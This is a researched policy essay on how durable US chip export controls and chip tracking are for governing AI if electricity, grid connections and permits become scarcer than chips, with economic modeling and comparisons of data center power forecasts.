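# How durable chip-based AI governance is if power becomes the scarcer input

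## How chips became a means of governing AI, and how data centers get power

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing capacity, or compute, that AI systems need. This compute comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most capable chips to China through export controls, which are legal rules that require permission to sell certain goods to certain countries or buyers. Researchers and legislators have also proposed chip tracking, which is any method of knowing where AI chips are and who holds them, from sales records to a location check built into the chip.

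These measures depend heavily on chips being scarce. Chips are the binding constraint on AI when a shortage of them sets the limit, so that more of any other input adds nothing. While that holds, whoever controls chips controls how much AI anyone else can build. But chips run on electricity, and developers now plan single sites that draw a gigawatt (GW), or one billion watts, which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Export controls can leave a developer short of chips, but a developer with plenty of chips can still lack a grid connection to power them.

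### From lithography machine to data center

The chip supply chain starts with the machines used to make chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV tools, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon wafers. Factories can make fairly advanced chips with older tools, but they must expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Other firms, including Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, supply the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers.

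Chip factories, or fabs, buy these tools. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China's SMIC makes processors for Huawei without EUV. Nvidia, AMD and Google design their AI chips and pay other companies to manufacture them. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that sits beside it and supplies it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory on one base, server makers build the result into racks, and cloud companies and AI developers install the racks in data centers.

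A shortage at any step delays every later step, so spare fab capacity doesn't help if the HBM has run out. Controls also take effect faster at some steps than at others. If a government blocks a shipment of finished chips, the buyer has less computing power within months. If it blocks an EUV tool instead, the buyer loses nothing this year, but its own factories will make fewer and worse chips for years afterwards.

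### Why chips are easier to control than other inputs

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and seventeen co-authors made the standard case for compute governance in a 2024 report, which Heim, Anderljung and colleagues summarize in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. The report argues that compute has driven much of AI's progress, and that the amount used to train notable systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Data and algorithms matter too, but anyone can copy them, whereas chips are physical objects with four properties that, according to the report, make them governable.

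Compute is detectable because training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialized chips, concentrated in data centers that consume a lot of power. It is excludable because a seller or government can keep a particular user from getting chips, which is much harder to do with a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and measure how many operations per second each one performs. The supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies, often just one, dominating chip design, manufacturing equipment and fabrication. This concentration strengthens the other properties because a government that wants to track or block chip shipments has to deal with only a handful of companies.

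Heim and colleagues also say that a control aimed at a fixed capability weakens with time, because better hardware and algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach it. They argue that the most capable models will probably still come from a few actors that governments can reach through compute, as long as more compute keeps improving performance. That argument doesn't cover specialized models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. A rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. They disclose that several co-authors worked at OpenAI, and acknowledge that many of the mechanisms had received only cursory study.

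The four properties do not include scarcity. Chips could be easy to detect, withhold and count, and could all come from one factory, even if a buyer already had more of them than it could run. A government could still block sales to that buyer, but this would do the buyer little harm. Detectability already depends partly on electricity, because a large power draw is one of the signs of a big data center.

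### Four jobs for chip-based governance

Heim and colleagues sort the uses of compute governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. A power shortage would affect some uses more than others, so a slightly different division is more helpful here.

The best-known use of chips in governing AI is denying access, which takes two forms that people often confuse. Quantity denial keeps a buyer from getting enough chips, while quality denial keeps it from getting the most efficient ones, however many others it has. Quality denial is measured by performance per watt, which is how much computing a chip or data center does for each watt it draws. A buyer with cheap, plentiful electricity can make up for poor performance per watt by running more chips, if it can get them, but a buyer short of electricity cannot.

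Governments can also govern AI by tracking who has computing power, without denying it to anyone. Sales records provide some of this information, as would a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who rent large amounts of compute. A government that knows which companies hold large clusters knows where to look when it is concerned about a new AI system.

Attaching conditions to access is a middle option between refusing a sale and only recording it. A seller whose customers cannot go elsewhere can require security testing, limits on resale, or screening of the customer's own customers. Buyers will accept these terms only as long as they prefer them to going without the chips, so conditions depend on the chips being hard to replace, much as denial does.

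Finally, chips can help verify agreements. If two governments or two companies agree not to train models above some size, each will want evidence that the other is complying. Data center operators can already see the number and type of chips a customer uses, when they run and how much internet traffic passes through. Heim and colleagues point out that traffic differs between training and serving, because a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic, while a cluster in training mostly reads data stored on site. They also discuss more ambitious devices, such as a chip that can make fast connections only to a small number of other chips, which would make it poorly suited to a large training run. Chips with such networking limits did not exist when they wrote. Another device is a shared "start switch" that would require several parties to approve a run before it could begin,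 modeled on the permissive action links that guard nuclear weapons.

### US export controls, October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls. Its October 2022 rules covered equipment for making advanced chips, as well as chips that exceeded set levels of both processing performance and connection speed. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower connections for the Chinese market. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and built the rule around total processing performance (TPP), with a main threshold of 4,800. TPP is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200, at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about half the threshold. BIS extended the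 controls to HBM in December 2024.

Policy then became erratic. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration had halted AI chip exports to China in April, and three months later it assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 sales.

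The current policy on sales to China dates from January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. The exporter must certify that the United States has a sufficient supply of the product and that making it for China will not divert global foundry capacity. The chips must pass independent testing in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures, including customer screening. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also lists safeguards on remote access as a condition. Shipments of the same chips from third countries, and transfers within China, still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy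 for Exports* (2026).

U.S. rules allow H200 sales to China, but few of these chips seem to have been delivered under license. House committee records, described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), list licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped." In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's own restrictions were part of the reason. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China was admitting limited deliveries under its own import licenses, and that most of each company's American allowance, understood to be up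 to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By early December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which the newest rule restricts. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details. Since November 19, 2026, anyone who exports or transfers covered chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute (roughly 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot avoid the license requirement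 by spreading a customer across connected sites. The requirement applies to later changes of use as well as to the original sale. Data centers that already provide such services have 90 days to obtain a license.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. It exempts qualifying US-headquartered companies from this requirement and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. A separate rule would extend restrictions to the affiliates of companies already on US lists, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until January 10, 2027.

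Congress may soon turn part of this into statute. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three bills into the annual defense authorization act, a step that Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the plan needed. The bills were not yet law on December 5, but Congress has passed the defense act every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes what each would do:

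- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and it also addresses remote access.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.
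- The Chip Security Act would oblige Commerce to set tracking rules for advanced AI chips that leave the country, based on either the chips' location or inventory checks.

The Chip Security Act matters most for tracking who has which chips, and its wording leaves a lot open. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and either a location signal or periodic on-site audits would qualify. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, objects that an operator who expects an audit can move incriminating chips out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors come at short notice. The objection seems right, though Commerce could address it in the regulations.

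The dispute over whether chips can report their own location is mostly within the industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible but had put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since partly settled the dispute. On November 30 it announced that foreign neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) would have to use Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that can keep track of processors so that the US government can audit them. Faisal, who reports the announcement, also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged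 to senators that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### How a data center gets its electricity

Power figures for data centers confuse people because they measure different things. IT power is what the servers themselves draw. Facility power adds cooling and the losses from converting grid electricity to the low voltages that chips use. Engineers express the relation as a ratio, power usage effectiveness (PUE):

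facility power = IT power × PUE

An H200 draws up to 700 watts. A server with eight of them draws about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip, because processors, memory, networking and fans also need power. With a PUE of 1.2, a reasonable figure for a modern site, the facility needs about 1.53 kilowatts per chip, so one gigawatt of facility power can run about 650,000 H200s. The 879,000 chips that BIS licensed for China would need about 1.3 gigawatts if each drew as much as an H200. The threshold in the remote-access rule, about 760 H200s, corresponds to little more than one megawatt, a small part of an ordinary commercial data center's capacity.

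Generating that power and delivering it to the site are separate problems. Delivery depends on transmission lines, substations and transformers. A country can generate plenty of electricity over a year and still be unable to power a new data center in a particular place, because the local lines are full or because demand on the hottest afternoon already uses every available power plant.

Before a large user or a power plant can connect to the grid, it must go through interconnection, a process of study, approval and construction. For a large new user, the utility models how the added load would affect the surrounding network, decides which upgrades are needed and who pays for them, and then builds them. The developer also needs permits, often from different authorities, which may cover land use, air pollution, water and backup generators. In June 2026 the US federal energy regulator moved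 to speed up data center projects (Deutscher, 2026, *US energy regulator moves to speed up data center projects*). But by late November developers faced a more fractured set of rules than ever, according to Allsup (2026, *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*).

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity at the data center, which is called behind-the-meter power. Gas turbines are a common choice, but developers still need the turbines, fuel and an air permit.

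"Power is short" can mean four different things. There may be too little generation, so someone has to build plants, or data centers have to cut their demand in the few hours when the grid is under most strain. There may be enough generation but no connection, and then on-site power can help. There may be no permit. Officials create that shortage and can end it by signing a document, so it is the one that most resembles an export license. Or there may be no equipment, because the makers of transformers, turbines and switchgear have sold their output years ahead. A permit doesn't solve that problem, and neither does a plan for on-site generation if the developer lacks turbines. All four look alike from outside, because finished chips sit unused in each case. But plant owners have leverage in the first case, utilities in the second, permitting officials in the third and equipment makers in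 the fourth.

American chip policy took shape while demand for chips exceeded supply, and the January 2026 rule reflects that shortage. An exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product and that sales to China will not take up foundry capacity, which makes sense if each chip sold to China could mean one fewer for an American buyer. If American buyers ran out of power before they ran out of chips, an exporter could truthfully certify that domestic supply was sufficient and look for customers in countries with spare electricity. The bills before Congress also focus on chips and chipmaking equipment. If electricity, permits or grid connections became a tighter limit than chips, how much could these bills and the rules already in force still do to deny access, track who holds chips, set conditions and verify promises?

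## Economic theory: control of one input when another is scarce

A chip rule costs a buyer computing power only if the buyer could have plugged in the missing chips. A short formula shows when that is so:

usable compute = min(N × p, P × e)

The compute a buyer can use is the smaller of N × p and P × e, where N is the number of chips, p is the performance of each chip, P is the available electrical power and e is performance per watt. N × p is what the chips could do if all of them had electricity, and P × e is what the electricity could support if there were enough chips to use it. Economists call this a fixed-proportions production function and use it for inputs that can't replace each other.

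e is p divided by the watts that each chip needs, including its share of cooling and other overheads. The calculation therefore simplifies to p multiplied by the number of chips the buyer owns or the number it can power, whichever is lower.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a study of the energy AI models use to answer requests, explains that output per second divided by power equals output divided by energy. An operator with a fixed power supply can therefore raise output per second only by getting more output from each unit of energy. The study describes many AI data centers as already in this position.

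*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that a chip's scarcest part likewise limits how many can be made. A control on HBM therefore reduces chip supply only when HBM is the scarcest part, and reduces computing power only when chips are also scarcer than electricity.

### What one more chip is worth

The shadow price of an input is the extra output that one more unit of it would bring. When chips are the limit, another chip adds p and another watt adds nothing. When power is the limit, another watt adds e and another identical chip has a shadow price of zero, so a government that withholds that chip does not reduce the buyer's output.

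*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) values an hour of one Nvidia H100 at $2.40, the going rental price. Its model facility has 100,000 of these chips and a design load of about 131 megawatts, or 1.31 kilowatts per chip. An operator with idle chips would therefore gain about $1.80 from each additional kilowatt-hour. Grid prices in the paper's examples run from 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Houston to 18.5 cents in southeastern California, so the shadow price of electricity can be ten to thirty times what the utility charges.

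Yet electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. At the Houston price, an H100 uses about seven cents of electricity per hour, or 3% of its rental price. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the general rule that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1% times the input's share of that cost. Doubling the price of electricity in Houston would make computing only about 3% more expensive. Akimitsu argues that the danger with such an input is losing the supply altogether. He is writing about minerals such as gallium, but the reasoning also applies to electricity. Refusing a grid connection could stop a rich AI company that a tax on data center power would barely slow.

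### A worked example

Suppose a buyer has one million standard chips, each drawing 2 kilowatts including overheads, so running them all takes 2 GW. Suppose also that the only substitute is a weaker chip that draws the same power and does a third of the work. The last column of the table gives output as the equivalent number of standard chips running at full speed.

| Power available | Chips owned | Chips running | Usable compute |
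|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 GW | 1,000,000 standard | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2.5 GW | 900,000 standard | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| 1 GW | 1,000,000 standard | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 GW | 900,000 standard | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 GW | 400,000 standard | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 GW | 1,000,000 weaker | 500,000 | about 167,000 |
| 3 GW | 1,500,000 weaker | 1,500,000 | 500,000 |

With 2.5 GW, the buyer has more power than its chips need, so losing 10% of them reduces its compute by 10%. With 1 GW, it can run only 500,000 of its 1 million chips, so losing 10% of them doesn't reduce its compute at all. The government would have to take away more than half of the chips to have any effect. Even a 60% loss, which leaves 400,000 chips, reduces compute by only 20%.

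The weaker chips have the opposite effect. A buyer with 1 GW who must use them loses two thirds of its compute, and buying more of them would not help because it has no power left to run them. To match its original compute, it would need 1.5 million weaker chips and 3 GW, three times the power it has.

Scarce power weakens quantity denial and strengthens quality denial. But if a target has spare power and can obtain large numbers of weaker chips, quality denial works only if the supply of those chips is also limited. Controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM limit that supply, which is a reason to keep them even if finished chips become plentiful in the West.

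A shadow price of zero applies only to another chip of the same kind. A buyer short of power can unplug an old chip and use the electricity to run a better one. The gain in output is the new chip's wattage multiplied by the difference in performance per watt. Replacing one of the weaker chips in the example with a standard chip triples the output from the same 2 kilowatts. A company with surplus old chips and no spare power may therefore still pay a great deal for better ones.

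The American export rule measures chips by total processing performance, which is a form of p, and doesn't measure efficiency directly. A buyer short of electricity would do just as well with slower chips that draw proportionately less power, since it could run more of them. The rule therefore keeps efficient chips from buyers only to the extent that the fastest chips are also the most efficient.

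The January 2026 rule combines both kinds of denial. It limits quality with a performance ceiling at roughly the H200's level, and quantity with a cap on sales of a product to China at half the volume shipped to American customers for use in the United States. IFP estimates that the sales cap allows at most about a million chips. The ceiling would matter more than the cap to a Chinese buyer short of power, but the cap matters a lot to a buyer with spare power, because it would use every additional H200.

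### "Watt's Law" and the cost tax

The best-known argument that power changes the value of chip controls is in Maryam Cope's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* (2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). "Watt's Law" holds that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, including chips, memory, networking, software and operations. Cope measures efficiency by the growth in tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per joule of energy, and presents the law as a rule of thumb, without a fixed schedule like the doubling in Moore's Law.

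This is the P × e half of the formula. Cope leaves out the other half because the brief assumes that power has already replaced silicon as the binding constraint on new capacity.

The brief's conclusion about controls is more qualified than its slogan. If China or other countries develop strong AI computing, even with less efficient chips, Cope expects chokepoints to weaken from "hard stops" into "cost taxes." Developers could adapt their workloads, train on larger clusters of weaker hardware and rebuild their software to suit it. Export controls would then be "time-buying tools" that a government has to pair with building capacity at home.

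A hard stop becomes a cost tax only if the target has enough weaker chips, enough spare power to run them, the engineering skill to make a much larger cluster work as one machine, and someone to pay for it. In the worked example, matching the original compute takes 1.5 million weaker chips and 3 GW. A target that can get only 900,000 of those chips recovers 60% of the original compute, at a higher cost, and can't buy the rest until its factories produce more. With plenty of weaker chips but only 2 GW, it would remain a third short.

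Where the target meets these conditions, the electricity part of the tax is small. Using the extra 2 GW all year at the Houston price would cost a little under $1 billion. If each standard chip's output were worth the $2.40 an hour that Newkirk and colleagues use, the recovered compute would be worth about $10.5 billion a year. The additional million chips and the buildings to hold them would cost far more than the electricity.

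Older accounts of quality denial put more weight on energy costs. *AI Chips*, published in 2020 by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that the energy costs of outdated AI chips "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels," and that using them meant overall costs and slowdowns at least ten times those of state-of-the-art chips. That may be true of very old chips, but a large company or a state can afford a threefold gap in efficiency. Tom's Hardware's *China and America's AI war isn't just about compute, it's about energy* describes Chinese technology companies complaining about the energy costs of domestic chips, and officials proposing subsidies in response. Quality denial there seems to act as a tax that raises costs, with the state offering to pay it.

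A forum post, *Chip production policy won’t matter as much as you’d think*, proposes that, for running models, chips a quarter as efficient are still the better choice if energy costs less than a quarter as much. This test compares electricity bills correctly but omits the cost of the chips. Because electricity is a small share of the total cost, a buyer of weaker chips can lose money even with free power if the chips are expensive for the work they do, or come out ahead at ordinary electricity rates if they are cheap enough.

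A more serious problem for Cope's argument is that if power limits AI everywhere, performance per watt becomes the most valuable thing a chip can offer, and denying a rival efficient chips hurts it more than before. The cost tax applies only to a rival with spare electricity. The brief's claims that power is now the binding constraint and that chokepoints are eroding can both be true only if power is short in the United States and plentiful in the country subject to controls. Cope may well have this in mind, since the brief warns that countries able to mobilize power and compute quickly could overtake the United States. But the argument then depends on a difference between countries, which "Watt's Law" as stated does not include.

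In an April 2026 interview (*Jensen Huang*), Patel asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang about selling chips to China. Huang replied that abundant energy substitutes for chips, and that a country with free power has no reason to care about performance per watt. Patel answered that a country with so much spare energy would gain compute from every chip it received.

Huang and Patel are both right under the formula. With unlimited power, e drops out, as Huang said, and this leaves N × p, so every chip counts in full, as Patel said. But Huang's argument also requires that China can make as many weaker chips as it likes, and his evidence was that Huawei had shipped "millions". According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, one large Huawei system uses 2.5 times as much power per operation as its Nvidia rival, and China is short of silicon, not power. If so, quantity denial still works against China.

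Controls can preserve a lead as well as buy time. A targeted country that starts with a quarter of the weaker chips it needs and doubles its stock every year reaches a fixed goal in two years, but it doesn't catch up with a leader that is also doubling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projected that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. On those numbers, controls delay China in reaching any given capability and also preserve an American lead for as long as American companies can power the chips they buy.

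How much either effect matters depends on what people do with the compute. Huang argued that China had already passed the threshold for the dangers Patel described. Patel denied that there was a single threshold, since more compute trains a better model and runs more copies of it. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) object to using compute as a measure of danger at all. They point to small targeting models that the Ukrainian military runs on processors with about a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200. Neither a chip shortage nor a power shortage would stop a system of that size. The formula is useful for analyzing frontier training and mass deployment, but it is of little use for small specialized weapons.

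### When the inputs aren't fixed

So far the example has treated chips and power as fixed amounts, but both can grow over time. Chips accumulate, so a sales ban stops new deliveries but leaves the buyer with the chips it already has. If the buyer with 1 GW and 500,000 idle chips adds 250 megawatts a year, it can switch on another 125,000 chips each year. For four years, then, even a complete ban on new chips would not reduce the number it could run. According to IFP, earlier generations of AI chips stayed in use for frontier training for about four years, so the last idle chips to be switched on would be near the end of their useful life at the frontier. The ban would also have long kept the buyer from replacing its chips with better ones. A ban on the quantity of chips can therefore end up limiting their quality if it lasts long enough.

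Operators can also get more computing from the same power. Chips lose little speed when they run slightly below full power, so a site with surplus chips can run more of them at lower power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) finds that within a fixed power budget, higher power per chip improves each chip's performance but not the cluster's total output. *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (2025), on a feature of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, reports energy savings of up to 15% with performance still above 97%, and up to 13% more total output from a facility with limited power. For its newer Rubin systems, Nvidia projects that power management and planning could fit up to 40% more chips into the same power budget.

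If each chip in the example runs 3% slower to use 15% less power, 1 GW can run about 588,000 chips and output rises by 14%. The buyer could then lose 41% of its million chips before losing any compute, down from half. Surplus chips therefore have some value, but a large surplus still protects a buyer from a moderate cut.

The supply of power can also grow if buyers are willing to pay. Newkirk and colleagues compared a grid connection with on-site gas and two solar-and-battery designs across the continental United States. The grid was usually cheapest on energy cost alone. They then added the value of the computing lost during each system's construction, which they assumed would take two years for solar, about four for gas, and two and a half to five for the grid, depending on the region. With that loss included, solar and batteries on a direct-current network were the cheapest option in 85%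 of locations. The share fell to about 55% if gas plants took three years.

In West Texas, such a solar system would deliver electricity at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly five times the Houston grid price. The difference adds about 28 cents to the cost of an H100-hour, or 12% of its rental value. A company that can sell its computing will readily pay that. It can also accept some interruptions, since Newkirk and colleagues find that raising availability from 99% to 99.9% isn't worth the cost anywhere if only the value of compute is counted.

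These costs are modeled for a site of about an eighth of a gigawatt, and the method counts each month of waiting as a loss of the chips' full rental value. That is appropriate for a company that already has its chips, but delay hurts a company less if it hasn't bought them yet, because it saves their cost while it waits. Still, the results suggest that for a well-funded American developer, a power shortage is mostly a delay of about two years, after which the shadow price of chips recovers.

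Buyers also plan ahead. The Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that a company expecting to run short of power orders fewer chips, which discourages chipmakers from expanding. A large stock of idle chips is therefore likely to come from a planning mistake or a delayed connection, and companies will try not to repeat it. Over several years, a developer plans chips and power together, and both have a positive shadow price, so denying chips slows expansion even in a country where companies complain more often about electricity.

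Which input is scarce can change quickly and differ between companies. In late 2025, Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. CNAS reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the bottleneck "goes back and forth." National totals hide these differences. Imagine a country with two companies that each have 1 GW, enough to run 500,000 standard chips. If one owns 700,000 chips and the other owns 300,000, the country has enough power for all million chips but runs only 800,000. The first company has 200,000 idle chips, and the second has 400 megawatts of unused power. Taking 100,000 chips from the first company would not reduce the country's compute, but taking them from the second would reduce it by 100,000 chips' worth, unless the two can trade.

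Concentration also matters because the relevant N and P for a single large training run are those of the sites that can work on it jointly. A government could have ample power in total but too little where the chips are. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argues that it matters more whether China can bring enough compute together.

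An American power shortage would reduce what the United States gives up by selling chips to China, but it wouldn't weaken the effect of denying them to China. IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, and that American customers lose 1.7 times the processing performance of each H200 exported. The calculation assumes that the supply of HBM can't expand and, implicitly, that American customers could power the B200s. If they couldn't, the B200s would have a shadow price of zero in the United States, and American users would lose no compute to the export. A Chinese buyer with spare electricity would still get the H200s' full output. Because Americans would give up less, denial would be harder to defend in the United States against companies with chips to sell.

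### Conditions, tracking and verification

If power becomes scarcer than chips, placing conditions on access to chips becomes less effective, as does denying access. A buyer that already has more chips than it can power will accept almost no conditions to get another of the same kind. It may accept many to get a more energy-efficient chip, so a seller would do better to attach its conditions to the newest generation.

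Tracking chips, by contrast, works even if nobody wants more of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking AI chips closely, at home and abroad, and require large compute providers to report where their data centers are. It also suggests tax incentives or infrastructure support for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centers. None of these measures relies on a chip shortage, although the paper also favors stricter export controls, which do.

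Scarcity affects how tracking gets started. A seller can make a location check a condition of sale only while customers are willing to buy on those terms, whereas a law that requires manufacturers to build the check into every exported chip applies to all new sales. Neither covers chips that buyers already have. A power shortage could make those chips more of a problem, because an owner without the electricity to run a chip loses no computing by hiding it and can switch it on when power becomes available. An inspector estimating what a country could train next year therefore has to count idle chips too.

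## Power forecasts: what AI needs and what can be connected

Most forecasters of AI's electricity demand start from expected chip purchases or past growth, calculate the power those would need, and assume it will be available. Their forecasts therefore don't show directly whether companies will receive chips faster than they can power them. For chip policy, the useful comparison is between these forecasts and what grids, turbine makers and electricians can deliver.

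### How forecasters get from chips to gigawatts

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) is an August 2025 white paper from a research institute for the power industry, with forecasts by Epoch AI, a group that measures trends in AI. For the largest training runs, the method comes down to one equation:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in training time)

The compute used for frontier training had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI assumed that hardware would become 33% to 52% more efficient each year and that training runs would get 10% to 20% longer, which spreads the same energy over more days. On those assumptions, the power needed grows 2.3-fold to 2.9-fold a year, slightly faster than the past rate of 2.2-fold, mainly because runs lengthen more slowly than before. They had been getting 25% to 50% longer each year, but many already last more than 100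 days, and a developer who trains for too long finishes with an outdated method.

EPRI estimated that the largest training runs needed 100 to 150 MW in 2025 and would need 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and more than 4 GW in 2030. The 2030 figure is cautious, since 100 MW growing at the past rate would exceed 5 GW in five years. Construction has kept up so far. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a running collection of findings, reported that the record for IT power at a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year.

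EPRI also estimated that AI data centers in the United States had 5 GW of capacity in August 2025 and could have more than 50 GW by 2030. It got similar growth from chip deliveries, capital spending by hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and lists of data centers. But the 5 GW figure looks much too low. Epoch AI counted about 30 GW of AI capacity worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that the United States has over 70% of AI data centers. These figures imply about 21 GW in the United States, about four times EPRI's estimate for a few months earlier.

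Nobody built 16 GW in those months, so the definitions or the data must differ. Forecasters also disagree about the power needed per chip. In a 2024 forecast, Epoch AI allowed 1,700 watts for each H100, including cooling and supporting equipment, while Newkirk and colleagues used about 1,310. That difference could explain a 30% gap, but not a fourfold one.

### How far apart the forecasts are

*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), projects that data centers' electricity consumption will double by 2030 and that consumption by AI-focused data centers will triple. The IEA now considers faster growth before 2030 less likely than it did before, because developers are short of grid connections, equipment and chips.

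Goldman Sachs expects data center power demand to grow faster than the IEA does. Mills (2026), in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*, reports the bank's October forecast of 170% growth between 2025 and 2030, with over 60% of it in the United States. That is 22% a year, compared with the IEA's 14%. In March, Goldman Sachs' *AI/DATA CENTER POWER DEMAND* (2026) had forecast growth of 220%, but counted from 2023. The two forecasts would match only if demand had grown by 19% in total between 2023 and 2025. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth at 17% in 2025 alone, so the two-year total was probably above 19%, which would make the October forecast the higher one.

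The usual baseline for the United States comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. As EPRI recounts, the laboratory found that data centers used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and that their demand could more than double again within about five years. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Epoch's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) extends the current trend to 100 GW by the end of the decade, twice the level in the EPRI paper a year earlier.

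The highest forecasts come from SemiAnalysis, which models data centers building by building and sells the results. Its *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) projects that the capacity added each year will quadruple between 2026 and 2030.

| Forecast | What it measures | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, August 2025 | US AI capacity | 5 GW (2025) | over 50 GW (2030) |
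| Anthropic, 2025 | US AI capacity needed | none given | at least 50 GW (2028) |
| IEA, April 2026 | Electricity used by all data centers worldwide | 485 TWh (2025), an average of 55 GW | 950 TWh (2030), an average of 108 GW |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, June 2026 | US data center capacity added per year | 21 GW (2026) | 84 GW (2030) |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | US AI power demand if the trend continues | none given | 100 GW (2030) |
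| Goldman Sachs, October 2026, in Mills | Data center power demand worldwide | 2025 level | 2.7 times that level (2030) |

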